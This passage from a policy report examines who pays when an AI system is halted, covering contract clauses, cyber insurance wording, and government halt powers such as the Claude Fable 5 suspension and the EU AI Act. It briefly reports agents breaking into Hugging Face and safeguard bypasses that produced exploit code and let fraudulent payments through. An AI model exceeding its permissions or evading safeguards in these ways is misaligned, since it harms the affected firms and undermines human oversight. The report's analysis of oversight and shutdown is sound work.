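Some customers have begun to ask their AI suppliers for the power to stop a system. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, explained why in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Companies can't unplug software that runs on someone else's machines, and large ones don't always know when a supplier has turned on a new AI feature. Customers want a way to intervene if the AI starts doing something they don't want.

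Such a clause can require the supplier to build a way to halt the system and to use it when the customer asks. The parties can agree in advance who may make the request, how quickly the supplier must respond and whether it should slow the system or stop it. Bhargava advises customers to make similar decisions internally, so they can limit the danger without disabling a technology they have paid for.

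She is more cautious about using contracts to recover losses. A contract can help allocate liability, but the injured party still has to show what caused the harm. That is difficult when a customer has retrained a supplier's model on its own data, because the cause may lie in the model, the data, the customer's supervision or a combination. She says some US states will not let a company escape responsibility by blaming the AI.

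A right to stop a system also does not help a customer whose supplier stops it unexpectedly. That customer needs a promise of continuity, such as a tested fallback, advance notice where possible, or compensation above the standard cap. A supplier may resist paying for a halt it considers necessary for safety, and a contract cannot require it to ignore a lawful government order.

Deployers may face such demands from their own clients. Gartner expects clients, and possibly insurers, to ask what a firm will do if its AI provider shuts down or loses control of a model. A deployer that promises them compensation takes on a new risk. If the retailer's technology supplier promised to cover the whole $2 million, it could recover almost none of that from the developer under standard terms from Anthropic or OpenAI. The supplier would have to pay the rest itself unless its insurance covered another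 company's outage.

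## Will insurance pay for a halt, and whose consent does it need?

A business that can't recover its losses from its supplier may turn to its insurer. Cyber insurance is the policy most likely to pay, as it covers income a firm loses when its computers stop working. But insurers designed it for attacks and breakdowns. They will often pay when a firm shuts down a system to contain an attack, but probably won't when it halts a model that is running normally and behaving dangerously.

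The evidence for this is policy wording. None of the insurers below appears to have drafted with a dangerous AI model in mind, so how their wording applies to a halt is an inference, and an arbitrator or court could read it differently. Large customers may also negotiate better terms.

### How cyber insurers measure a loss

Business interruption cover replaces lost profit, which is usually much less than lost sales. Zurich's *Cyber Solution Policy*, a UK wording, covers the net profit the firm could not earn, plus costs it still had to meet, such as wages. Zurich calculates the loss by the hour and deducts any savings or service credits. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance*, a US equivalent, also leaves out sales that customers only delay.

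Suppose the online retailer in the earlier example missed $2 million of sales during its three-day halt, and the unsold goods would have cost it $1.2 million. Its insurable loss is at most $800,000.

The halt must also last longer than a waiting period. The policy Coalition (2026) arranged for Barton-upon-Humber Town Council in England has a standard waiting period of eight hours and an "enhanced" period of one hour. Sidlesham Parish Council's *Cyber Insurance Policy* (2025) also has a waiting period of eight hours, while BCS Insurance Company's *Cyber Insurance July 2023 to June 2024* (2023), a US policy, has one of ten.

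Zurich pays only for losses after the waiting period ends, but CFC's *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025), an Australian policy wording, covers an outage from its beginning if it outlasts the waiting period. If the retailer lost money at a steady rate, an eight-hour wait would cut its claim to about $711,000 with Zurich and leave it at $800,000 with CFC. Neither would pay for a halt that engineers reversed within an hour or two, unless the firm had bought a shorter waiting period.

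Both English councils have a limit of £250,000 and pay the first £1,000 of a loss themselves. That limit may suit a small council, but it would cover less than half of the retailer's loss.

### Five types of cover

Insurers differ most over what must cause the interruption. A sample US form from Chubb (2019) covers only a "Malicious Computer Act", such as hacking or a virus. Beazley adds system failures if they are "unintentional and unplanned". Zurich and CFC also cover some human errors, such as a mistake in maintaining a system.

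Deliberate shutdowns became an issue in 2017, when companies took their own systems offline to escape two fast-spreading attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. Marsh's *Voluntary Shutdown* (2017) reported that few cyber policies made clear whether the insurer would pay for such shutdowns. Marsh, an insurance broker, was promoting a policy form that explicitly covered shutdowns to comply with an enforceable legal requirement or to limit the firm's own interruption loss. If no law requires the halt, a firm that stops a model to protect outsiders may not be covered, because the halt can increase its own loss.

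Product recall insurance is probably a poor fit for AI halts. Insurers generally sell it to makers of physical goods, such as food or cars, to pay for withdrawing items that could injure someone. A developer that runs its model in a data centre has no goods to withdraw, and the harm it wants to prevent may be fraud or a cyberattack rather than injury. A recall policy might be more likely to pay if the model controlled a robot or a medical device.

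| Cover | Trigger | Waiting period and limit | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business interruption | An attack; with some insurers, also a breakdown or human error | 8 or 10 hours in the policies above; £250,000 for each council | With Zurich, failure of the firm's own products; power and telecommunications failures |
| Voluntary shutdown | The firm takes its system offline to deal with an attack or, with CFC, a privacy breach | As for business interruption with Zurich and CFC | Shutdowns for other reasons |
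| Supplier's outage | An attack or breakdown at a supplier | As for business interruption with Zurich and CFC | With Beazley, suppliers with no written contract; with Zurich, internet and utility failures |
| Closure by an authority | An order to take the firm's own system offline after a cyber event (CFC) or in formal proceedings (Zurich) | As for business interruption | Seizure of systems (Zurich); "Governmental Orders" unless added back (Coalition) |
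| Product recall | Typically, a product that could cause injury or damage | Set by each policy | Typically, products that are merely disappointing or unprofitable |

### A developer or deployer halts its own system

A firm has its strongest insurance claim when it shuts down to contain an attack. Zurich counts a voluntary shutdown as an interruption if the firm acted to "minimise, avoid or mitigate" a security event, defined as unauthorised access, malicious software or an attempt to overwhelm the system with traffic. CFC pays if going offline was reasonable and necessary to manage a cyber event and prevent a wider loss. Either insurer would probably pay a developer that suspended its model because intruders had entered its servers.

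It is less clear whether tricking a model counts as an attack. In the bank example, criminals got fraudulent payments past a model by using certain wording. Zurich's definition of unauthorised access includes use of a system by authorised people "in an unauthorised manner", which arguably describes what the criminals did. But Zurich could answer that the criminals submitted the payments in the ordinary way and the model misclassified them.

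Cover for a halt prompted by a false alarm may depend on the policy's wording. CFC covers suspected cyber events as well as actual ones, so a firm that had good reason to suspect an attack should have a claim even if it was mistaken. Zurich accepts a shutdown to "avoid" a security event, but also requires the interruption to arise directly from one. If engineers found that there had been no attack, Zurich could argue that no security event caused the interruption.

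Suppose instead that there has been no attack, but tests show that a model will explain how to make a pathogen, and its developer withdraws it. Insurance would probably pay the developer nothing, even though this is the kind of precautionary halt that matters most for safety. Zurich expressly excludes voluntary shutdowns from its system failure cover, and Beazley requires an unplanned interruption. CFC covers sudden downtime from a bug, but this model was running until its developer switched it off. The developer would also face Zurich's exclusion for products, including software, that fail to perform as intended.

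A deployer that switches off its own application has much the same problem, although it may be able to blame human error. If an employee gave an agent the wrong permissions and the firm had to stop it, the firm could argue that the interruption arose from that mistake. Zurich's system failure cover expressly excludes voluntary shutdowns, but its cover for negligent errors in programming and maintenance does not. An insurer would probably reply that the firm's decision caused the interruption. CFC excludes errors in a system's design, which would rule out cover for many faults that a model acquires in training.

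Leaks of personal information are an exception. CFC treats an accidental disclosure as a cyber event even if no attacker is involved. A deployer that took its chatbot offline because the chatbot was revealing customers' records would therefore have a good claim, but one that did so because the chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice probably would not.

Agents that exceed their permissions are harder to classify. CFC covers "unauthorised system access" without specifying that a person must be responsible, whereas Zurich's definition refers to a person or persons, and Chubb requires a malicious or fraudulent act. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a Chubb policyholder in Hugging Face's position might have had to show that someone acted maliciously, even though the intrusion itself was clear. OpenAI would have had an even weaker claim, because Zurich's definition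 concerns access to the systems of the insured firm or its service provider, and Hugging Face was neither. OpenAI would have had to base its claim on what the agents did inside its own network.

### A supplier's halt stops the deployer

A deployer that loses access to a developer's model needs insurance against a supplier's outage, known as dependent or contingent business interruption cover. *AEye on Coverage* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, suggests that cyber or property insurance may pay when an AI failure disrupts a supply chain. Whether the deployer can recover its losses depends largely on why the developer halted the model.

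If the developer was responding to an attack on its own systems, Zurich would probably pay, because it expressly covers a service provider's voluntary shutdown to mitigate a security event. CFC and Beazley might well pay too, since both cover outages caused by attacks on suppliers. Chubb would again require a malicious act.

If there was no attack, the deployer's cover may depend on whether the halt counts as intentional. Beazley covers an "unintentional and unplanned" interruption of a supplier's systems, but does not specify whose intention matters. A precautionary halt is unplanned for the deployer but deliberate on the developer's part. The more natural reading is that the intention of whoever operates the system matters, which would defeat the claim. Zurich's wording is clearer, because it excludes voluntary shutdowns from system failure, including those by service providers. CFC requires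 the supplier's outage to be "sudden, unexpected and continuous", which a halt could be, but also requires it to arise from an attack, a technical failure or an operator's error.

The deployer may have trouble proving any of this. A developer may announce only that it has suspended a model for safety reasons, but Zurich expects proof of loss within six months of the event's discovery. The claim could then depend on internal reports that the developer has no obligation to share.

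Indirect customers may also lack cover, because Beazley covers outages only at suppliers with which the policyholder has a written contract. It gives an outage at an unrelated company that disrupts the policyholder's business as an example of what is not covered. A firm that buys customer service software may have a contract with the software's seller but none with the developer whose model the software uses. If the developer's model stops while the seller's own computers keep working, Beazley could refuse the claim.

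A supplier that has promised its customers compensation also needs liability insurance, because interruption cover generally excludes what the supplier owes to others. CFC offers cover for breaches of contract in providing technology services, but excludes service credits, agreed damages and penalties that the supplier owes only because it promised them in the contract. The supplier in the last section that promised to cover a $2 million loss could therefore be uninsured for that promise.

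### A government orders the halt

CFC pays when a government body with jurisdiction over the policyholder expressly requires it to take its systems offline in response to a cyber event. A government order to halt a model because of its dangerous abilities would not meet this condition unless there had also been an attack or a leak.

Zurich covers a shutdown that an authority orders during formal proceedings against the firm, but only if the interruption also arises from another insured cause. A firm would probably have the strongest claim if its chatbot had leaked personal data and a privacy regulator had ordered the firm to shut it down. An emergency order issued before any investigation might fall outside the clause. Zurich excludes government seizure or destruction of computer systems, but an order to stop serving customers involves neither. Coalition's summary of cover lists "Governmental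 Orders" among its general exclusions, though a policyholder can have some exclusions modified.

These clauses can be a poor fit for an emergency halt, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 shows. The government's order barred only foreign nationals from using the model, but Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. If Anthropic had held CFC's standard cover, CFC could have accepted that the order caused some of the loss and disputed the rest, because the government had not expressly required Anthropic to cut off American users. CFC could also have disputed whether a way around a model's safeguards counted as a cyber event.

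The government gave Anthropic's customers no order, so they would have had to claim under cover for a supplier's outage, which is difficult when the halt is deliberate. An order to a developer may therefore leave thousands of deployers unpaid even if the developer's own insurer pays.

### Which costs need the insurer's consent?

A firm generally does not need its insurer's permission to stop a system. The consent clauses in these policies mostly apply to money the firm spends afterwards. But under CFC's shutdown clause, a halt must have been reasonable and necessary, so the firm has to justify its decision later.

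Zurich requires prior written consent for investigators, lawyers and the extra costs of keeping a business running. It promises not to withhold or delay consent unreasonably. If a firm can't reasonably obtain consent in time, Zurich will approve necessary costs afterwards, but only for an event that the policy covers. A retailer that switched to a rival model without asking would have to pay for the substitute itself if the original halt turned out not to be covered.

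CFC lets a firm spend money without consent for 72 hours after discovering a cyber event, except on ransom and other extortion costs. Any outside company the firm pays must be on CFC's approved panel. A rival AI developer is unlikely to be on that panel, so a deployer that wanted to buy emergency access to another model would be wise to ask CFC first, even within the 72 hours. The same applies to hiring specialists in AI behaviour if the panel consists mainly of hacking experts.

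Chubb is more permissive, letting a firm pay to shorten an interruption without prior consent, though the firm needs consent to hire accountants to calculate its loss. Beazley's *First Party Cyber* (2021) requires consent before a firm incurs extortion costs, but only notice of an interruption loss. Under Coalition's stricter policy summary, firms bear any expenses they incur without prior written consent. They must also do nothing that increases the insurers' exposure. An insurer might cite this requirement against a firm that halted its system unnecessarily, but would find that harder if the halt had prevented a larger insured loss.

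The firm bears some costs even if the insurer accepts its claim. Beazley does not count prepaid services as extra expenses, so a deployer could not claim for capacity it had reserved on a second model before the halt. Zurich excludes the cost of finding and correcting software errors from its interruption cover. A developer would therefore have to pay its own engineers to repair the model.

A firm can reduce the uncertainty by asking its insurer, before an emergency, to confirm in writing which shutdowns it will cover and to add suitable specialists to its panel. In 2017, Marsh advised its clients to check whether their policies imposed conditions before or after a voluntary shutdown. An agreement with the insurer could influence which halt methods a firm is willing to approve in advance, but this is an inference from the wording, and none of these documents records how firms have behaved.

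### AI exclusions and specialised policies

For years, insurers covered some AI risks without mentioning them. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI system because it covered data breaches in general. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers are now defining their AI cover explicitly, more often by excluding risks than by accepting them.

The most prominent exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard insurance forms. In January 2026 it introduced an optional exclusion, CG 40 47, for commercial general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. According to *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising out of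 generative AI. Gallagher warns that it may apply even if AI was only one of several causes.

ISO's definition covers any model that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text and code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Most of the models this reference discusses would fall within it.

It is too early to tell how many insurers will use the exclusion. According to the trade report *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them. But Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were still considering their options and that the extent of adoption might not become clear until policies came up for renewal. One interviewee expected some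 form of AI exclusion to spread rapidly to most types of insurance.

General liability insurance was never likely to pay for a firm's own interruption, so CG 40 47 does not directly remove cover for a halt. It still changes the firm's choice, because a deployer whose insurer adopts the exclusion may have to pay for injuries if it keeps a dangerous system running, and for the interruption if it stops.

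Insurers have also begun to sell cover that explicitly mentions AI. Coalition (2024) introduced an endorsement (an addition to a standard policy) for an "AI security event", in which AI causes a failure of computer security. This could help a firm whose attackers used AI, but it still applies only if security fails. Coalition (2025) added help, including technical and legal support, with deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images). Neither product was designed for a developer that halts its own model as a precaution.

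The wider market seems similarly limited. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) finds that most specialised AI policies cover only particular risks, and that older policies may already have covered many of these. A large developer might privately negotiate cover for precautionary halts, but none of the standard wordings or AI endorsements described here clearly provides it.

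### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers set prices based on past losses, but they have little reliable data on AI. Econofact adds that they fear extremely large claims. The largest developers already have trouble buying enough liability insurance, and some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover for emerging AI risks as it might need.

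Halts also produce many claims at once, which is a problem for insurers. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that a single model's failure could affect many applications. The same is true of a halt. If 10,000 deployers relied on one model and each had a valid claim for £250,000, the insurers would owe £2.5 billion. The Barton council's annual premium, before tax, was £177, so one payment of £250,000 would use up the annual premiums of about 1,400 similar councils. A council is unlikely to lose that much income, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why an insurer might exclude halts of widely used models. Zurich and CFC already exclude major internet and power failures, which also affect many policyholders at once.

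Voluntary halts are also a problem for insurers because the policyholder decides when they begin. An insurer might worry that a developer would withdraw a model for commercial reasons and call it a safety measure, or keep a profitable model offline longer than necessary because the insurer was paying. It could cover only part of the loss or require independent evidence of danger.

Weil and colleagues argue that insurers can encourage safer behaviour by charging less to firms that meet safety standards or obtain certification. Car insurers already offer discounts for careful driving. Insurers could likewise charge a lower premium to an AI deployer that has tested its shutdown procedure and can switch to another model. Some cyber insurers already help policyholders reduce risk. Coalition monitors its policyholders' systems, and CFC warns its own about threats.

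The argument works best if the same insurer covers both the interruption and the harm that the halt might prevent. An insurer that covers only the interruption saves money when the firm keeps its model running. One that would also have to pay the victims has a reason to want an early halt and may be willing to pay for it. This is an inference from the insurers' incentives. The new exclusions separate AI liability from other cover, which would weaken the effect.

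Insurers would also need to know which controls reduce losses. Econofact compares AI insurance with cyber insurance, which became more useful as insurers gathered data on incidents, though assessing the risks could require technical expertise and intrusive access to firms' systems. It expects AI to be harder because it is more complex and changes faster. Weil and colleagues, who also favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, accept that the worst disasters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and test the limits of what anyone can insure.

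## Which public authorities can already order a halt, and at whose expense?

Several governments can already make an AI company stop a system. Most of these powers come from laws on exports, product safety or online content, which seldom address the cost of a halt. The closest case so far to a government halt of a commercial frontier model is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which was based on export controls.

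### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take the model down.

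Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. "Foreign person" here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so Anthropic would have had to check every user's citizenship and residence. Because it could not do this, it withdrew both models from everyone, although the letter had not explicitly ordered a shutdown. All its other models stayed available, giving customers an immediate but weaker fallback.

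The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the halt did little to limit what attackers could do. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

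Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to its letter and their foreign employees, according to the text quoted by Tech Policy Press. On 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day and was to return to cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

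The classifier that Anthropic added before the relaunch blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers were still slightly inconvenienced after the halt ended.

### Was access to a model an export?

Commerce cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. Commerce can send one confidentially to a single company without first publishing a rule, so it can act unusually quickly.

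Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so outsiders can at least examine the grounds Commerce claimed. Perez, however, describes the letter as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated.

The main doubt is whether letting a foreigner use Fable 5 counts as an "export". US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators think Commerce lacks this power now.

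Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal the technology. A rival laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that the argument would succeed. The regulations already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make a controlled item. But the letter named the two models and identified no such item.

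The licence requirement's worldwide scope is even harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports a risk from foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported capabilities, but knows of no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country.

No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Legion then dropped its case, according to a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic had complied on the first day and negotiated with the White House. A legally doubtful order can therefore keep a model offline for weeks before a judge considers it, and the next developer to receive one will know little more than Anthropic did about whether it is valid.

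### Who bore the losses?

Anthropic and its customers bore the expense of the halt, as far as the public record shows. Anthropic mentioned no government payment and gave no figure for lost revenue in either of its statements. Forbes reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a secondary source that advised readers to check with Anthropic.

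Anthropic also took on work that will continue after the suspension ends. It is creating a team to watch for reports of new bypasses around the clock. It promised the government early access to future models, staff to work beside official testers and "a significant compute allocation" for government research. Only part of this is a cost of the halt, because some of it continues earlier cooperation and Anthropic presents it as voluntary. Still, a company trying to get its best product back into service would find it hard to refuse such requests.

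Among customers, Legion's losses are the best documented, though only in its own complaint. The company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to apply the order precisely. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That seems strong, since the model had been on public sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, which would have restored its access but not compensated it for its losses.

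The halt was meant to improve security, but the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, also lost access in the middle of an evaluation.

A halt limited to foreign users would have cost less. In response to the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to assess whether they need controls to establish AI users' nationality. A developer with such controls could exclude foreigners and keep serving everyone else. But it would have to pay for the checks every year, and its users would have to hand over identity documents, in case the government issued another such order.

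Officials can sometimes get a developer to hold back a model without issuing an order. In late June OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of partners. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements. The delay affected a new model and took nothing away from existing customers. If officials made a similar request about a deployed model, complying could leave the developer worse off than obeying an order, because its contracts may excuse an interruption required by law but not a voluntary one.

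### The EU AI Act, article by article

The European Union's halt powers are more explicit. Most of them concern "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. The AI Act places many duties on a system's "provider", the firm that puts the system on the market, which need not be the developer of the underlying model. For example, a software company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model can be the tool's provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

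Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The article gives no public authority the right to use this function. The provider must also describe the oversight measures in the technical documentation and the instructions for use. The provider therefore pays to build the stop function, while the deployer pays the person who watches the system.

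Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The duty does not cover a system that meets every requirement but turns out to be dangerous.

Article 26 covers some of that gap by requiring the deployer to suspend use of a system that may be dangerous when used as instructed, even if there has been no breach of the Act. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, but does not have to prove the danger. It loses the use of a system it may have paid for, and the article does not provide for reimbursement.

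Article 79 applies to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and does not comply with the Act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can't exceed 15 working days. If the operator doesn't act adequately in time, the authority must take provisional measures itself. The maximum deadline is three weeks, longer than the whole Fable 5 suspension, but an authority can set a much shorter one in an emergency.

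Two related articles widen this power. Under Article 82, an authority can require action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 83 covers persistent formal failings, such as missing technical documentation.

Perez concludes that these powers affect a system's presence on the market, and that no public authority can stop a running system. This seems too strict because, as he acknowledges in a footnote, the Act defines recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. An authority can apparently order the provider to disable the system, though it cannot operate the stop function itself. If the provider obeyed promptly, the result would be much the same.

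Article 93 of the Act is the provision closest to the Fable 5 case, because it concerns general-purpose models. The European Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine equals about 11 days of a large developer's total revenue. If one model brought in half of that revenue and customers did not switch to the developer's other models, a halt of more than 22 days would cost more in sales than the fine. The fine alone may therefore not outweigh the cost of a long halt, though a developer that defied the Commission would also face lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Compliance should be easier than it was for Fable 5, because the Act governs the EU market and a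 developer could presumably block users by location and keep serving the rest of the world.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when its systemic risks are unacceptable. However, they decide for themselves whether the risks are acceptable.

### What applies now

The powers took effect before most of the duties. The articles on national authorities and on the Commission's requests have applied since 2 August 2026. Articles 14, 20 and 26 were due to apply from the same day to systems on the list of sensitive uses, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

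This weakens Article 79, because an authority has to find that a system breaks the Act, and most of the requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Until December 2027 the power is probably most useful against practices the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The Commission's power over general-purpose models does not depend on the postponed rules, so it is stronger for now.

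Even the full Act would leave many halts for companies to decide. The bank in the earlier example used AI to detect payment fraud, which is not on the list of sensitive uses, and the entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. An online retailer's shopping assistant would not normally be high-risk either. Article 26 would therefore not require either firm to suspend use of its system, in 2027 or later.

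### Recovering the authorities' costs

An authority that investigates an AI system has to pay for testing, expert advice and staff, but it may be able to recover these costs from the company. Article 15 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, lets member states authorise their authorities to reclaim all the costs of their activities, including tests, in cases of non-compliance. The AI Act extends the regulation to AI systems and to every type of operator that the Act covers, so an authority could charge a deployer as well as a provider.

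Article 15 lets national authorities recover their costs only if their country has chosen to allow it and the operator has broken the law. An authority that acts under Article 82 against a compliant but dangerous system would therefore have to bear its own costs, as would one whose investigation finds nothing wrong. Since Article 15 is for national authorities, the Commission probably can't use it to recover what it spends on a request under Article 93.

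Article 15 covers only the authorities' own costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an authority spends €300,000 testing a recruitment tool that breaks the Act, and that the tool's recall costs employers €5 million in delayed hiring. The authority could reclaim up to €300,000 from the provider if national law allowed it. The employers would have to rely on their contracts or other law to recover the €5 million.

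### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea's law comes closest to giving public authorities the power to trigger an emergency stop. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which dates from 2020, lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a firm that develops the technology, uses it or provides services based on it. It is closer to an order, because the firm must comply unless it has good cause not to.

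The trigger is fairly clear but narrow. A model that was helping someone make a pathogen could meet it, but one that let fraudulent payments through would not, no matter how large the losses. "Good cause" is vaguer, though a hospital could surely claim it if switching off its system would endanger patients.

The law does much less to make firms prepare for a halt. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish details of how emergency shutdown should work, but may only recommend that firms adopt them. A firm that saved money by never building a shutdown method might then argue that it had good cause for failing to comply quickly, which would leave the government able to stop only the firms that had paid to build one.

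Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated institution. This arrangement could have an advantage, since the health or transport ministry could act as soon as it noticed a danger in its own field, without first persuading an AI regulator. But two agencies could make conflicting requests, or each could wait for the other.

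Article 60 contains no rule on costs, so a firm that shuts down bears its own losses unless it can recover them under other law. A newer statute, the Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, provides for public funding of research into how to implement the shutdown. That research could reduce readiness costs for everyone, but the Act doesn't pay for any firm's equipment or staff. The Act also lets the minister order a business to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, with a fine for disobedience. The order comes after an investigation, so it is less suitable for emergencies.

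### Other laws

The EU and South Korea are unusual in having binding rules on stopping an AI system in operation. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards, company policies and other instruments on AI, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, the older South Korean act and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four cover stopping a service or a customer's use of it. His count depends on what he chose to include, and he does not claim to cover every country.

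Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, while deployers and users must report the incident and help with the response. State agencies can require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authority can have them suspended or terminated, even before an incident occurs, if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm.

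Chinese law mainly addresses content. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. The 2026 rules on AI services that imitate human interaction also require a company that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and to keep the records. This duty applies without an order, so the company has to decide for itself when a threat is major enough to justify losing the income.

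Perez finds no AI-specific law in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, but these laws do not let the state order a halt in response. The bills that would create such powers have not become law.

A Californian statute requires an AI developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has altered the system so that it can no longer label AI-generated content. A licensee that keeps using the system can face a court injunction and have to pay the public authority's legal fees. The state can therefore recover the cost of enforcing a halt, but only for a labelling breach, which has little to do with emergencies.

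The bill that became Montana's Right to Compute Act in 2025 originally required firms that use AI to control critical infrastructure, such as power or water facilities, to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. Amendments appear to have removed that duty, and the final act seems to require only a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. One such standard, the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, recommends having a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, so a careful firm may build a shutdown mechanism anyway. The act's main purpose is to protect the lawful use of computing resources. The state must show a compelling interest before restricting that use, which could make a state halt order harder to defend.

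Older and more specialised laws sometimes reach further than the new AI statutes. Texas law requires the state to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe operating condition. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Perez's count of seven laws out of 40 excludes vehicle codes, so it probably understates the share of AI systems that some authority could stop.

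A legal power is also of little use to an authority without the staff or technical means to exercise it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment.

The table shows who bears the cost under these powers before any contract or insurance policy shifts it. Whether the state must compensate a firm for a lawful or mistaken order is a separate question.

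| Who may order a halt | Trigger | Available methods | Who pays at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Risk that technology reaches foreign military intelligence (one of the grounds used for Fable 5) | Licence requirement for foreign users | Anthropic and its customers, in the Fable 5 case |
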